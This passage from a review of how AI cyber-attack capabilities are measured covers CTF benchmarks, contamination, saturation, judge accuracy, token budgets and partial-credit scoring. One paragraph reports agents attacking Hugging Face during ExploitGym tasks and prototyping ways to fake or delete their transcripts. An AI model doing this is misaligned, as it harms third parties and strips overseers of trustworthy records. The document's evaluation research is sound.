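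The low scores on obfuscated programs are some evidence that models did not recall the flags. Obfuscation changed the code but not the flag, so a model that recognised the challenge and remembered the flag could have submitted it for any version. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the supplied program, and models almost always solved those. Without them, success on the obfuscated versions would be about 5% to 12%.

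A remembered method would be much harder to rule out, because it stays the same in every variant. Testing for it would require changing the vulnerability itself, which is close to writing a new challenge.

Changes to a challenge can also raise scores. Zhuo and colleagues varied network ports, file locations and flags between runs, and added irrelevant code. After four attempts at each challenge, DeepSeek-V3 had solved 217 with these variations and 156 without them. One reason is that an environment with a set-up error fails every time if it stays the same, but sometimes works by chance if it is varied. Scores may therefore change after an alteration for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

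### Live competitions

Testing agents in a live competition avoids published solutions until the first write-ups appear, but it is hard to test several agents without disrupting the event. Giving each agent its own account would fill the scoreboard with extra teams, while with a shared account, the first agent to solve a challenge would mark it as solved for all the others.

CTFusion puts a program between the agents and the competition server. The program keeps a separate record for each agent but presents them to the server as one team. When an agent submits the first correct flag for a challenge, the program forwards it to the server. It checks later submissions from the other agents itself, so each agent can still attempt the challenge from the beginning.

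Live events also allow a comparison with people. The best of the six combinations in CubeCTF ranked 90th among 1,059 teams, and the best in UIUCTF ranked 335th among 985.

The main drawback is that the test is hard to repeat. Most of these competitions lasted about two days, so Lee and colleagues could not run the agents often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Nobody can later run a newer model on the same challenges under the same conditions, because the solutions may be public by then. The software also works only with competitions on the CTFd platform, which hosted at least 45 of the 192 online competitions that CTFtime recorded from January to August 2025.

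AI use may also reduce the supply of good competitions. OtterSec, a security company, says in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI solves challenges for less skilled players and then writes them up. It adds that only very hard challenges still distinguish between players, which leaves newcomers without a clear way to improve. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that even challenge designs that resist language models lose their protection as write-ups enter training data.

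### Private challenges and recent vulnerabilities

Testers can compare models over time by reusing private challenges, as long as the challenges stay secret. But outside researchers can't inspect these challenges for exposed flags or faulty checkers. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a tester who runs a model on its developer's servers sends the challenge to the developer.

Private sets can make results from different developers hard to compare. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on the CyScenarioBench benchmark and notes in a footnote that each lab's scores come from unique tasks. A difference between two labs' scores might therefore reflect the tasks rather than the models.

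Real vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training cutoff are easier for outsiders to check, but cutoffs differ between models. GPT-4.1's is June 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is early 2025, so a flaw disclosed in September 2024 would be new only to GPT-4.1. A fair comparison can include only flaws disclosed after the latest cutoff, and testers have to replace those flaws as newer models arrive.

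The training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen a flaw, because developers may discuss or fix it in public before they announce it. An agent with internet access can also look up the details once they are public. Someone also has to build each environment and confirm that the attack is possible, which took hours per flaw for CVE-Bench.

### CTF-Dojo and training on captured flags

Researchers can also use flag checks to select training data. Zhuo and colleagues built CTF-Dojo, a training environment, from 658 challenges that appeared in 50 competitions between 2011 and 2025. The files came from pwn.college, a public archive developed at Arizona State University. A language model wrote the configuration files needed to run each challenge, which can take an experienced person up to an hour. Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed automated checks in all three builds.

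Zhuo and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempt the challenges, and saved every trajectory that ended in a captured flag. This produced 1,006 trajectories covering 274 challenges. To prevent easy challenges from dominating, they kept at most two trajectories per challenge, which left 486. They used these to train Qwen3 models of three sizes.

The largest version's pass rate rose on all three standard benchmarks, from 60.0% to 83.5% on InterCode-CTF, from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF Bench and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. The Cybench gain is five tasks, and most of the additional solves came from InterCode-CTF, the easiest set. The improvement is still large for fewer than 500 examples.

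Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that also appeared in the benchmarks, so the gains shouldn't come from memorised flags. But the training and test challenges have the same format, and many competitions reuse similar tricks. The trained model's higher scores on the three benchmarks could therefore reflect greater skill at attacking software in general, at solving competition puzzles, or both.

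The researchers' data collection also shows how a model can learn published methods without an obvious trace in its training data. They put write-ups, with the flags removed, in the prompts of the models that generated the trajectories, then deleted the write-ups from the saved trajectories. Two of the researchers checked a 20% sample to make sure that the agents' reasoning didn't repeat or paraphrase the hints. The agents' actions can still follow a published solution, and a contamination check that searches the training data for text from the write-up would probably miss this.

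Using the flag as the only filter also means that nobody examines how the agent got the flag before the trajectory becomes training data, as *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out. If an agent found an exposed flag, the filter would keep that trajectory as a success, and the next model might learn to search for exposed flags instead of exploiting the target.

### How Cybench became saturated

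When Cybench appeared in 2024, the best model had a pass rate of 17.5%. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI capabilities, lists 38% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives average single-attempt success in Anthropic's own tests as 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

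Anthropic concluded that the benchmark no longer provides enough information about frontier models' capabilities. According to AI World, Anthropic had already described it as saturated in the Opus 4.6 system card.

These scores cover 35 of the 40 tasks because Anthropic's infrastructure could not run the other five. A model that solved those 35 but failed the other five would score 87.5% on the full set. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 attempts at the 35 tasks, so its average failure rate on them is unlikely to be above about 1%, if the attempts were independent.

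Other developers' capture-the-flag tests have run into the same problem. OpenAI stopped reporting results on high-school challenges because they had become too easy to provide a useful signal. On its professional-level challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. That score is less impressive than it sounds because it counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model's chance of success on a single attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

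1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 25% on every challenge, 12 attempts would give a score of about 97%.

Cybench is unsaturated for some models and set-ups. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's coding model, Code World Model, solved ten of the 40 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the three models it was compared with had similar results. The report attributes these scores to the limits of frontier models, but Anthropic's results show that stronger models don't share these limits.

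In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), four agent systems working under rules against cheating solved 17 of 33 Cybench challenges between them. The 16 unsolved challenges include failproof, robust-cbc and diffecient, three of the five tasks on which Kouremetis and colleagues found no clean baseline pass. Because the two studies used different agents, this overlap suggests that some Cybench tasks are still difficult without a published solution, at least for the models tested.

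### Uses of an old public benchmark

A near-perfect score on Cybench shows that a model, in the agent system used for the test, can reliably produce the flags for a varied set of professional challenges. If the flags are static and the solutions public, the score doesn't show how well the model would handle a new challenge of the same difficulty. Near-perfect scores also can't distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that near-saturated benchmarks understated the gap between GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview, which was much better at developing exploits.

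On old public challenges, low scores can be more informative than high ones. Exposure to solutions normally raises a score, so a model that still fails these challenges probably lacks the skill, provided that the agent system works. Testers can also use an old set to check the agent system. If a model that normally solves nearly all of Cybench suddenly solves only half, a likely cause is a broken tool or an overly strict time limit.

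An old benchmark that is not yet saturated may still rank models correctly, even if it overstates their abilities. In the CTFusion study, GPT-4.1 came first, Gemini 2.5 Flash second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third on both old and live challenges. However, two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

When several models solve nearly every challenge, testers can compare the cost of solving them. *Beyond Success Rate* uses Cybench to compare agents with their costs included, though it counts the tools as free. Memorisation can distort cost comparisons too, because a model that remembers the method may need fewer steps.

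Saturated challenges are also useful in jailbreak tests, because a baseline near 100% makes any loss of ability under a jailbreak easy to see. But a jailbroken model may retain more of its ability on a familiar challenge than on a new one, since repeating a known solution takes less reasoning. Dynamic flags would not remove this bias, so a tester would also need new challenges to estimate its size.

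## When the exploit uses a different vulnerability

An agent can also capture a flag with a real exploit for the wrong vulnerability. Suppose a tester gives an agent an image-processing program with a known memory error and asks for an exploit. While reading the source code, the agent notices another error nearby that is easier to exploit, and uses it to get the flag. The capture shows that the agent can break into the program, but not whether it could have exploited the error the tester assigned.

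The problem is most serious in benchmarks built from real software, because old versions of real programs often contain several flaws. Most of these benchmarks accept any method that achieves the goal. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that designers score the outcome instead of the method because exploitation is open-ended.

### ExploitGym's two-stage rule

In ExploitGym, an agent can reach the flag only through unauthorised code execution. Wang and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent submits the correct flag and a judge agent then finds that the exploit used the supplied vulnerability. The judge receives the tested agent's full trajectory, its starting materials and every file it produced. Wang and colleagues use an agent rather than a single model query because the judge has to look up and compare information over several steps.

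The gap between flags and successes is large. These are the results for all seven models, with a two-hour limit per task and standard defences switched off:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
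| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The models captured 575 flags in total, but 206 of these captures (36%) did not count as successes. Wang and colleagues read trajectories to find out why and saw two patterns. More often, the agent came across a more powerful flaw near the supplied one, such as neighbouring code with weaker input checks, and switched to it. In rarer cases, the agent decided that the supplied flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for a new one, sometimes by reading source code and in a few cases by fuzzing, which means running the program on many generated inputs to see what breaks.

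### Error or evidence of skill

Whether these 206 captures are errors depends on the purpose of the test. Wang and colleagues use successes as their main measure because this allows a controlled comparison, since every model has to solve the same problem, and because it suits defenders who want to know how serious a particular flaw is. A capture through a different flaw gives no information about the severity of the one under study.

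When the goal is to estimate danger, captures that use a different vulnerability count as evidence of greater skill. An attacker who wants to get into a system has no reason to care which flaw the exploit uses. An agent that abandons a failed approach and finds another way in has also done something harder than the task required, since it had to discover the flaw as well as exploit it. Wang and colleagues call the finding an important sign of capability.

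The choice of measure affects how fast the models seem to be improving. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, successes slightly more than doubled, from 54 to 120, while flags more than tripled, from 65 to 210. Flags captured through other flaws rose from 11 to 90. A safety team that tracked only successes would have missed most of the growth in flags. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, however, successes grew about tenfold and flags about sixfold. Mythos Preview also had an additional instruction file, which may have affected how closely it kept to the supplied flaw.

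The success count probably understates how many of the supplied flaws a model can exploit, because an agent that already has the flag has little reason to continue. GPT-5.5 exploited the supplied flaw in 120 tasks and used another route in 90. In those 90, it might also have exploited the supplied flaw if the easier one had been absent, but the only way to find out is to repair the easier flaw and rerun the task.

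The flag count can overstate the danger. The targets are old versions of programs, and Wang and colleagues point out that agents may already know of other vulnerabilities in them. Exploiting a publicly known flaw in outdated software shows less ability than discovering a new one, and an exploit for the known flaw would not work against an up-to-date system.

A test of jailbreaks can use either measure if it applies the same one throughout. Suppose a jailbroken GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags. The model captured 210 without filters, so the jailbroken version would have kept 43% of its capability. Dividing the 90 flags by the 120 successes would give 75%, which is meaningless because the two numbers measure different things.

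### The opposite choice in CyberBinGym

Several ExploitGym researchers later worked on *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that accepts exploits of flaws other than the intended one. *CyberBinGym* gave agents compiled programs from before and after a security update, without the source code or a description of the flaw. The agent had to work out what the update fixed and attack the old version. The researchers read the trajectories of runs that captured a flag, but only to reject those that did so without an exploit, such as by directly accessing the test environment.

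Agents captured flags through genuine exploits in 26 of the 300 runs: 20 by GPT-5.6, six by Claude Opus 5 and none by Kimi K3. In 17 of the 26, differences between the two versions led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In seven, the comparison influenced the search but didn't reveal that flaw, and in the other two its influence was unclear. In four of the seven, GPT-5.6 judged the repaired flaw too weak and looked for a better one. While attacking Ghostscript, a program that processes documents, it concluded that the repaired flaw only disclosed information, then found an exploitable flaw in a different part of the program.

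ExploitGym's rule would probably have rejected those seven captures and perhaps the two unclear ones, or 27% to 35% of the total. That is close to the 36% in ExploitGym, although 26 runs are too few for a precise comparison. The stricter rule would also have excluded some of the benchmark's best evidence that agents can assess how useful a flaw is.

Wijayadi and colleagues also score separately whether the agent can trigger the repaired flaw, using an input that must crash the old version but not the new one. GPT-5.6 passed this test in 88 of 100 tasks, Opus 5 in 85 and Kimi K3 in 64. Even together, the two scores don't show that the crash and the exploit used the same flaw, because an agent can trigger one flaw for the crash test and use another to capture the flag.

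### How accurate the judges were

ExploitGym's success counts depend on the accuracy of its judges. Wang and colleagues used two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each running as an agent with the same instructions and evidence. To validate them, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 flag-capturing trajectories from different models and types of target, then resolved their disagreements. They excluded one trajectory that neither could classify. Of the remaining 58 exploits, 30 used the supplied vulnerability and 28 used another.

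The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human labels on all 58 trajectories, and the Claude judge matched them on 56. The Claude judge mislabeled two exploits of unrelated flaws as using the supplied one, but correctly labeled all 30 exploits that did use it.

These are good results, but the check covered only part of ExploitGym's definition of success. The researchers labelled whether an exploit reached and triggered the supplied flaw. The definition also excludes exploits that reproduce a published one, and agreement on whether an exploit used the supplied flaw doesn't show that the judges can recognise copying.

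For the main results, both judges reviewed 313 captures, which equals the total for the five models other than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. They agreed on 294 (93.9%), and Wang and colleagues accepted those verdicts. Human reviewers settled the other 19. This procedure misses errors that both judges make. The audit found no shared errors in the 56 trajectories on which the judges agreed, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would make 19 of the 294 verdicts wrong.

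### Mythos Preview's 157 successes

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had only the Claude judge, the one that made errors in the audit. That judge accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits, or about 7%, and rejected the other 26. If it was equally accurate on Mythos Preview's captures, its 69 rejections imply a somewhat larger number of unrelated exploits, *U*:

*U* × 26/28 = 69

*U* is therefore about 74. The judge would have caught 69 of these and counted the other five as successes, so the model's true number of successes would be about 152 instead of 157.

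This estimate is extrapolated from only two errors. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's error rate on unrelated exploits is about 1% to 24%, so the number of wrongly accepted exploits could be from 1 to 21. Even with 21 removed, Mythos Preview would have 136 successes, more than GPT-5.5's 120. Mythos Preview's trajectories may also be harder to judge than those in the audit, particularly for an older, weaker model.

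The calculation assumes that the judge never rejected an exploit that used the supplied flaw. The 19 disagreements cast some doubt on this, because each judge accepted roughly half of the disputed exploits, and so did the human reviewers. In the extreme case, the Claude judge was wrong all 19 times, accepting nine or ten of the 116 unrelated exploits and rejecting nine or ten of the 197 that used the supplied flaw. At those rates, it would have wrongly accepted about five of Mythos Preview's exploits and wrongly rejected about eight, for a true total of around 160. The published figure of 157 is therefore probably close, but the judge's errors could have moved it in either direction.

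### Whether a judge makes the score subjective again

*PACEbench* (2025), which scores by flags alone, defends them as unambiguous and verifiable by a program. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to language-model judges because the verdicts are inaccurate and depend on the model chosen. They worry especially about benchmarks that are also used for training, where an inconsistent judge would reward the same exploit in one run and not in another. ExploitGym seems to give up the main advantage of its flags by adding a judge.

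ExploitGym's judge has an easier task than a judge that reads code from a jailbroken chatbot and estimates whether it is dangerous. The flag already shows that the attack had an effect, so the judge only has to determine which vulnerability the exploit used. It can examine the exploit files, the full trajectory and the input that triggers the supplied vulnerability. People can answer the same question independently, which made the audit possible.

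The judge also sees only runs that captured a flag, so it can only withdraw credit. GPT-5.5 captured a flag in 210 runs, so even a bad judge could not give it more than 210 successes. A bad judge could still make the score too low, which is the more dangerous error for a team that wants early warning of a new capability. Wang and colleagues publish the flag count next to the success count, which shows readers how much the score depends on the judge.

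This defence is weaker when the trajectory is incomplete or unreliable, since a model may leave out its reasoning and an agent may be able to tamper with the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had captured the flag in the intended way, and they researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts. METR reports that they built working prototypes for faking tool calls. Checking the method can therefore give agents a reason to falsify the evidence the check relies on. Testers can reduce this risk by storing records of the agent's actions where it cannot alter them and by rerunning the submitted exploit themselves.

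It is also sometimes unclear what counts as the supplied flaw. In one CyberBinGym task, all three models crashed the target, the data-processing library Apache Arrow, in a similar way. Opus 5 concluded that the flaw it had found only allowed reading memory, and stopped. GPT-5.6 changed the layout of the input until it could overwrite memory, which led to a working exploit. Reviewers might disagree about whether this was a skilful use of the same flaw or the use of a neighbouring one. An exploit may also combine two flaws and need both. A better judge or a longer trajectory would not settle such cases unless the tester first decided how much of the attack has to depend on the supplied flaw.

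Judges may also make the same mistakes as the models they review. GPT-5.5 was both a tested model and a judge, and Opus 4.6 judged its own runs as well as those of Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. If a model misunderstands a flaw while attacking it, a judge with similar training may accept the same mistaken explanation. Using judges from two companies makes this less likely for the 313 captures that both judges reviewed, but not for the 262 that only Opus 4.6 reviewed. Wang and colleagues report the audit's results for all the tested models together, so the results don't show whether judges erred more often on models similar to themselves.

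### Running the exploit on a patched version

A tester can replace part of the judge's work by running the exploit on a version of the program in which developers have fixed only the supplied flaw. If the exploit still works, it didn't need that flaw. In *BountyBench* (2025), an exploit passes only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one. In one task, the agent logs in as one user and deletes another user's project, and the same attack has to fail once the developers have corrected the permission check.

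*From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined vulnerability demonstrations produced with language models and ran many of them against patched software. Four of the five calibration cases tested this way still gave the signal that was supposed to prove the vulnerability. In three of them, the script caused the failure itself. One passed an empty value to an OpenSSL function, which can crash any version of the encryption library, and a comment in the script described it as a simulation. In the fourth case, the checker counted a deliberate emergency stop in the program as a sign of the flaw. Five cases are too few to establish how common such errors are, and the signals were mostly crashes rather than captured flags.

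A failure on the patched version is weaker evidence than a success. Exploits of memory errors often depend on exact addresses, and rebuilding a program can change them. An exploit of an unrelated flaw may therefore fail on the patched version only because an address has changed, and the test would wrongly count it as an exploit of the supplied flaw. Real updates also tend to contain much more than one repair. In CyberBinGym, the median difference between the old and new source code was 1,003 lines in about 30 files, so an update could easily have fixed the unrelated flaw as well.

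One remedy is to let the agent adapt its exploit to the patched version. If it captures the flag again, it didn't need the supplied vulnerability. A tester can also run agents on the patched version from the start to measure how often they capture the flag by another route. Both tests require extra runs, which cost an average of about $3 to $35 each for the six ExploitGym models with published costs, and failure in either test doesn't prove that no other route exists.

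Web attacks allow a simpler check, because the tester can see which part of the site the agent attacked. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) first confirms that the exploit had its effect, for instance by reading a random string from the database. It then compares the address the agent attacked with the one in the reference solution, so an agent gets no credit for a flaw of the same type elsewhere on the site. The check is repeatable, but it could reject a valid exploit that reaches the supplied flaw through another page, or accept one that uses a different flaw at the same address.

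Lee and Brumley also use patched programs instead of a judge, comparing the vulnerable and patched versions of V8 to decide whether an input triggers the right bug. For code execution, they run the exploit on the vulnerable version several times with new random values. Passing these runs is strong evidence that the exploit works reliably, but an exploit of another flaw in the same version could apparently pass too. The method avoids the judge's inconsistency but doesn't fully establish whether an exploit uses the intended vulnerability, which ExploitGym's judge was meant to decide.

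A language model can also review the checker before the test instead of reviewing every run afterwards. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system in which one agent writes a program to verify an exploit, a flag check tests that program, and another agent criticises it. One early draft of the program didn't check whether the target was running the vulnerable version of a library. The finished program applies the same rules to every exploit, and people can inspect those rules. But it can exclude only the alternative routes that someone has thought of, and in ExploitGym some agents found routes by searching for flaws nobody had pointed out to them.

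## Failed captures, partial progress and harms that have no flag

A model that could carry out an attack may still end a run without the flag because the challenge is broken, the run is too short, the software around the model is badly designed or the model refuses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested a model on 50 challenges from the security company Irregular and gave credit only for the exact flag. It calls strong performance on them necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help real attackers. The report is right that strong performance is not sufficient, but it is doubtful that it is necessary, since a low score can result from problems with the test and a model can help attackers in ways that no flag measures.

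### Broken challenges

If nobody can solve a challenge, every model scores zero on it. InterCode-CTF, the high-school set, contains several such tasks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excluded ten of the set's 100 tasks as erroneous. One of them requires a public key and an encrypted file, but the encrypted file is missing from the list of supplied files. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* dropped tasks that Google DeepMind had already excluded and fixed minor faults in the benchmark's software. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) has an appendix on issues in all three standard benchmarks.

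If ten of 100 tasks are broken, a perfect agent would score 90%. This matters most for strong models, because one that seems to have levelled off may have solved every solvable task. The difference is small for a weaker model, since 40 captured flags are 40% of all 100 tasks and 44% of the 90 working ones.

Tasks that no model solves may be broken, or they may be the hardest ones, so deleting them isn't a safe way to repair a benchmark. Running a known solution, such as Cybench's solution scripts, shows whether a task is broken or just hard. Zhang and colleagues also added an automatic probe that checks whether each task's server is running and reachable.

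### Token budgets

Every test stops the agent at some limit on tokens, steps, time or money. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular raised their usual limits. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate *s* went up by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget *B* doubled:

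*s*(*B*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *B*

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. This pattern can hold only over a limited range, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

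AISI has published scores for Claude Mythos Preview at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, but they don't show the effect of the budget. As AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains, the two easier levels of challenge had the smaller budget and the two harder levels had the larger one. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives these results:

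| Level | Token budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 2.5 million | about 95% |
| Apprentice | 2.5 million | about 85% |
| Practitioner | 50 million | about 93% |
| Expert | 50 million | 73% |

The model did better on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice tasks. The larger budget is a plausible reason, but the table isn't enough to confirm it.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares token limits fairly by estimating results on the same suite under each one. It uses the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimated horizon was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first.

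The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A safety team that kept its old limit to make results comparable would underestimate both current capabilities and how fast they are improving.

The effect of token budget is at least as clear on cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. No model completed AISI's 32-step corporate network attack until it had at least 30 million tokens.

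According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, however, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could add very little there. This is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's 73% on expert tasks at 50 million tokens, unless the two results cover different tasks or different versions of the model.

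Single runs are affordable even at high token limits. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at 50 million tokens and less than $60 for the most expensive. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks must each be run several times. A model that succeeds 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing five runs in a row. Irregular suggests choosing a token limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls as longer runs begin to succeed, then rises once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. The token limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what attacks would cost, but testing at that limit can greatly understate what the model can do.

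Many published scores come from much smaller budgets. CTFusion limited each attempt to about $3, and Lee and colleagues found that running out of money was among the most common causes of failure, along with stalled runs and agents that gave up. The limit could also have affected their comparison of old and live challenges. If the live ones took longer to solve, the limit would have cut off more attempts at them, widening the gap in scores even without contamination.

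Testers can also let the agent submit more answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows up to 999 submissions per run, so a small mistake in the first answer doesn't fail the run. The extra submissions are harmless when the flag is long and random, but they give an agent about a 10% chance of guessing a four-digit code. The study also uses a language model as a judge to stop runs that keep submitting equivalent answers, but the judge has no role in scoring.

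### Scaffolds and elicitation

A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, passes it the results and manages its memory. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that in logs from InterCode-CTF, many agents failed because a Python library was missing and they couldn't fix the errors they got when installing it. A tester can prevent this by installing the library in advance. Other agents had everything they needed and wrote a complete script but couldn't debug it, which is closer to a real limit of the model.

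Elicitation means improving the set-up to get the best performance out of a model. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which it greatly changed the result. Meta originally reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows and 24% on advanced memory corruption in its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google's Project Zero team raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent.

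Their other example isolates the scaffold's effect less cleanly. Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, reached 92% on InterCode-CTF after five weeks of elicitation, compared with 40% in the original study. Petrov and Volkov attribute both figures to GPT-4o, but the original study used GPT-4 in 2023, before GPT-4o existed. Palisade also left out the unsolvable tasks. The scaffold probably accounts for much of the increase, but not all of it.

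Palisade then ran AI tracks at two hacking competitions in March 2025. The first had 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that agents could solve without contacting another machine. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of them. One of those four teams had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another had spent 17, but the test was too easy to show whether the extra work helped.

The second competition had 62 challenges of more varied kinds:

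| Agent | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| Palisade's React&Plan agent | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's software was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. That would leave around 21 challenges it could attempt. The Claude Code agent solved at most five of those, so the missing feature explains only part of the fall. A tester who had only this agent would have put AI performance at 8%, while another agent at the same event achieved 32%.

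Weak scaffolds and low budgets also affect jailbreak tests. If they reduce the number of solves by the same proportion with and without safeguards, the estimate of retained capability stays the same but becomes less precise. But the proportions may differ. For example, a jailbreak that makes the model work in encoded text uses extra tokens, so a tight budget would exaggerate the loss of capability.

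### Working exploits that miss the flag

An exploit can also succeed without producing the evidence that the checker requires. In ExploitGym, code that took control of the target but didn't start the flag-reading helper would fail. For its last step, ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark by Lee and Brumley, requires the exploit to use a system function that JavaScript can't normally reach, and to do so from the browser engine's main thread. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that this rejects exploits that finish in a secondary thread or by starting an existing helper. An exploit that passes in ExploitGym could therefore fail in ExploitBench, although both tests measure code execution.

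Unreliable exploits are another source of missed successes. ExploitBench gives credit only if a submission succeeds in all three of its runs. If an exploit works with probability *r* each time, independently, it passes with probability *r*³. That is 51% for an exploit that works 80% of the time, and 12.5% for one that works half the time. The agent can submit as often as it likes, and in ten submissions the second exploit would have a 74% chance of passing at least once. An attacker who can retry might find either exploit good enough.

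When the only flag is at the end of a long attack, a failure gives no information about the later stages. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial control systems. AISI points out that this doesn't show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network.

### Four ways to score partial progress

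Since a zero can mean so many things, several benchmarks record how far the agent got. Four of them do so in quite different ways:

| Benchmark | What earns partial credit | What decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Correct answers to questions about the attack | Comparison with an answer key | The questions give hints |
| DeepRed | Milestones taken from a published solution | A language model reading a summary of the log | Errors in the summary, and credit for only one route |
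| ExploitBench | 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code | Programs that test the exploit | Most of the checks are specific to V8 |
| FrontierCyber | Evidence from planted markers, and other useful findings | Programs, human experts and a scoring agent | Some of the credit depends on judgement |

#### Questions in Cybench

Cybench divides each task into subtasks, each with a question and a fixed answer. The agent gets one question at a time and may submit one answer to each. The answer to the last question is always the flag. Zhang and colleagues report the share of questions the agent answered correctly and, separately, whether it captured the flag with this guidance.

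In the website task described earlier, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly. It didn't identify the file with the faulty check on the one-time code, but the next question named that file. GPT-4o therefore gave its later answers, including the flag, with help that an agent in the normal test doesn't get.

The scoring is as objective as a flag check, but most of the answers are facts about the target, not effects on it. An agent can identify the faulty file without being able to attack it. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as the type of value that gets past the check in this task, because there are only a few types. A guided capture is good evidence that the agent could carry out the exploit, but weak evidence that it would have found the flaws alone.

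#### Milestones in DeepRed

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) present DeepRed, a benchmark of ten challenges that run on full virtual machines. They divided the published solution to each challenge into milestones, such as recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. One language model summarises the log of a run, and a second uses the summary to decide which milestones the agent reached.

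The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed an average of 35% of the milestones, and the weakest completed 5%. In preliminary testing, no agent captured the final flag of any challenge, so a flag check alone would have given every model the same score. Some agents gained access to an ordinary user's account and then searched for the flag without trying to become an administrator. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of the 60 permitted steps.

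These results are weak evidence about the strongest models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, and AISI had meanwhile found that Mythos Preview could take over an entire simulated network.

The researchers checked the judge against people. Four raters labelled 60 logs, with two raters for each, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

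κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Average kappa was 0.78 between human raters and 0.72 between the best combination of models and the human raters. If chance agreement were 55%, for example, the human raters would have disagreed with each other on about 10% of the labels and with the combined models on about 13%.

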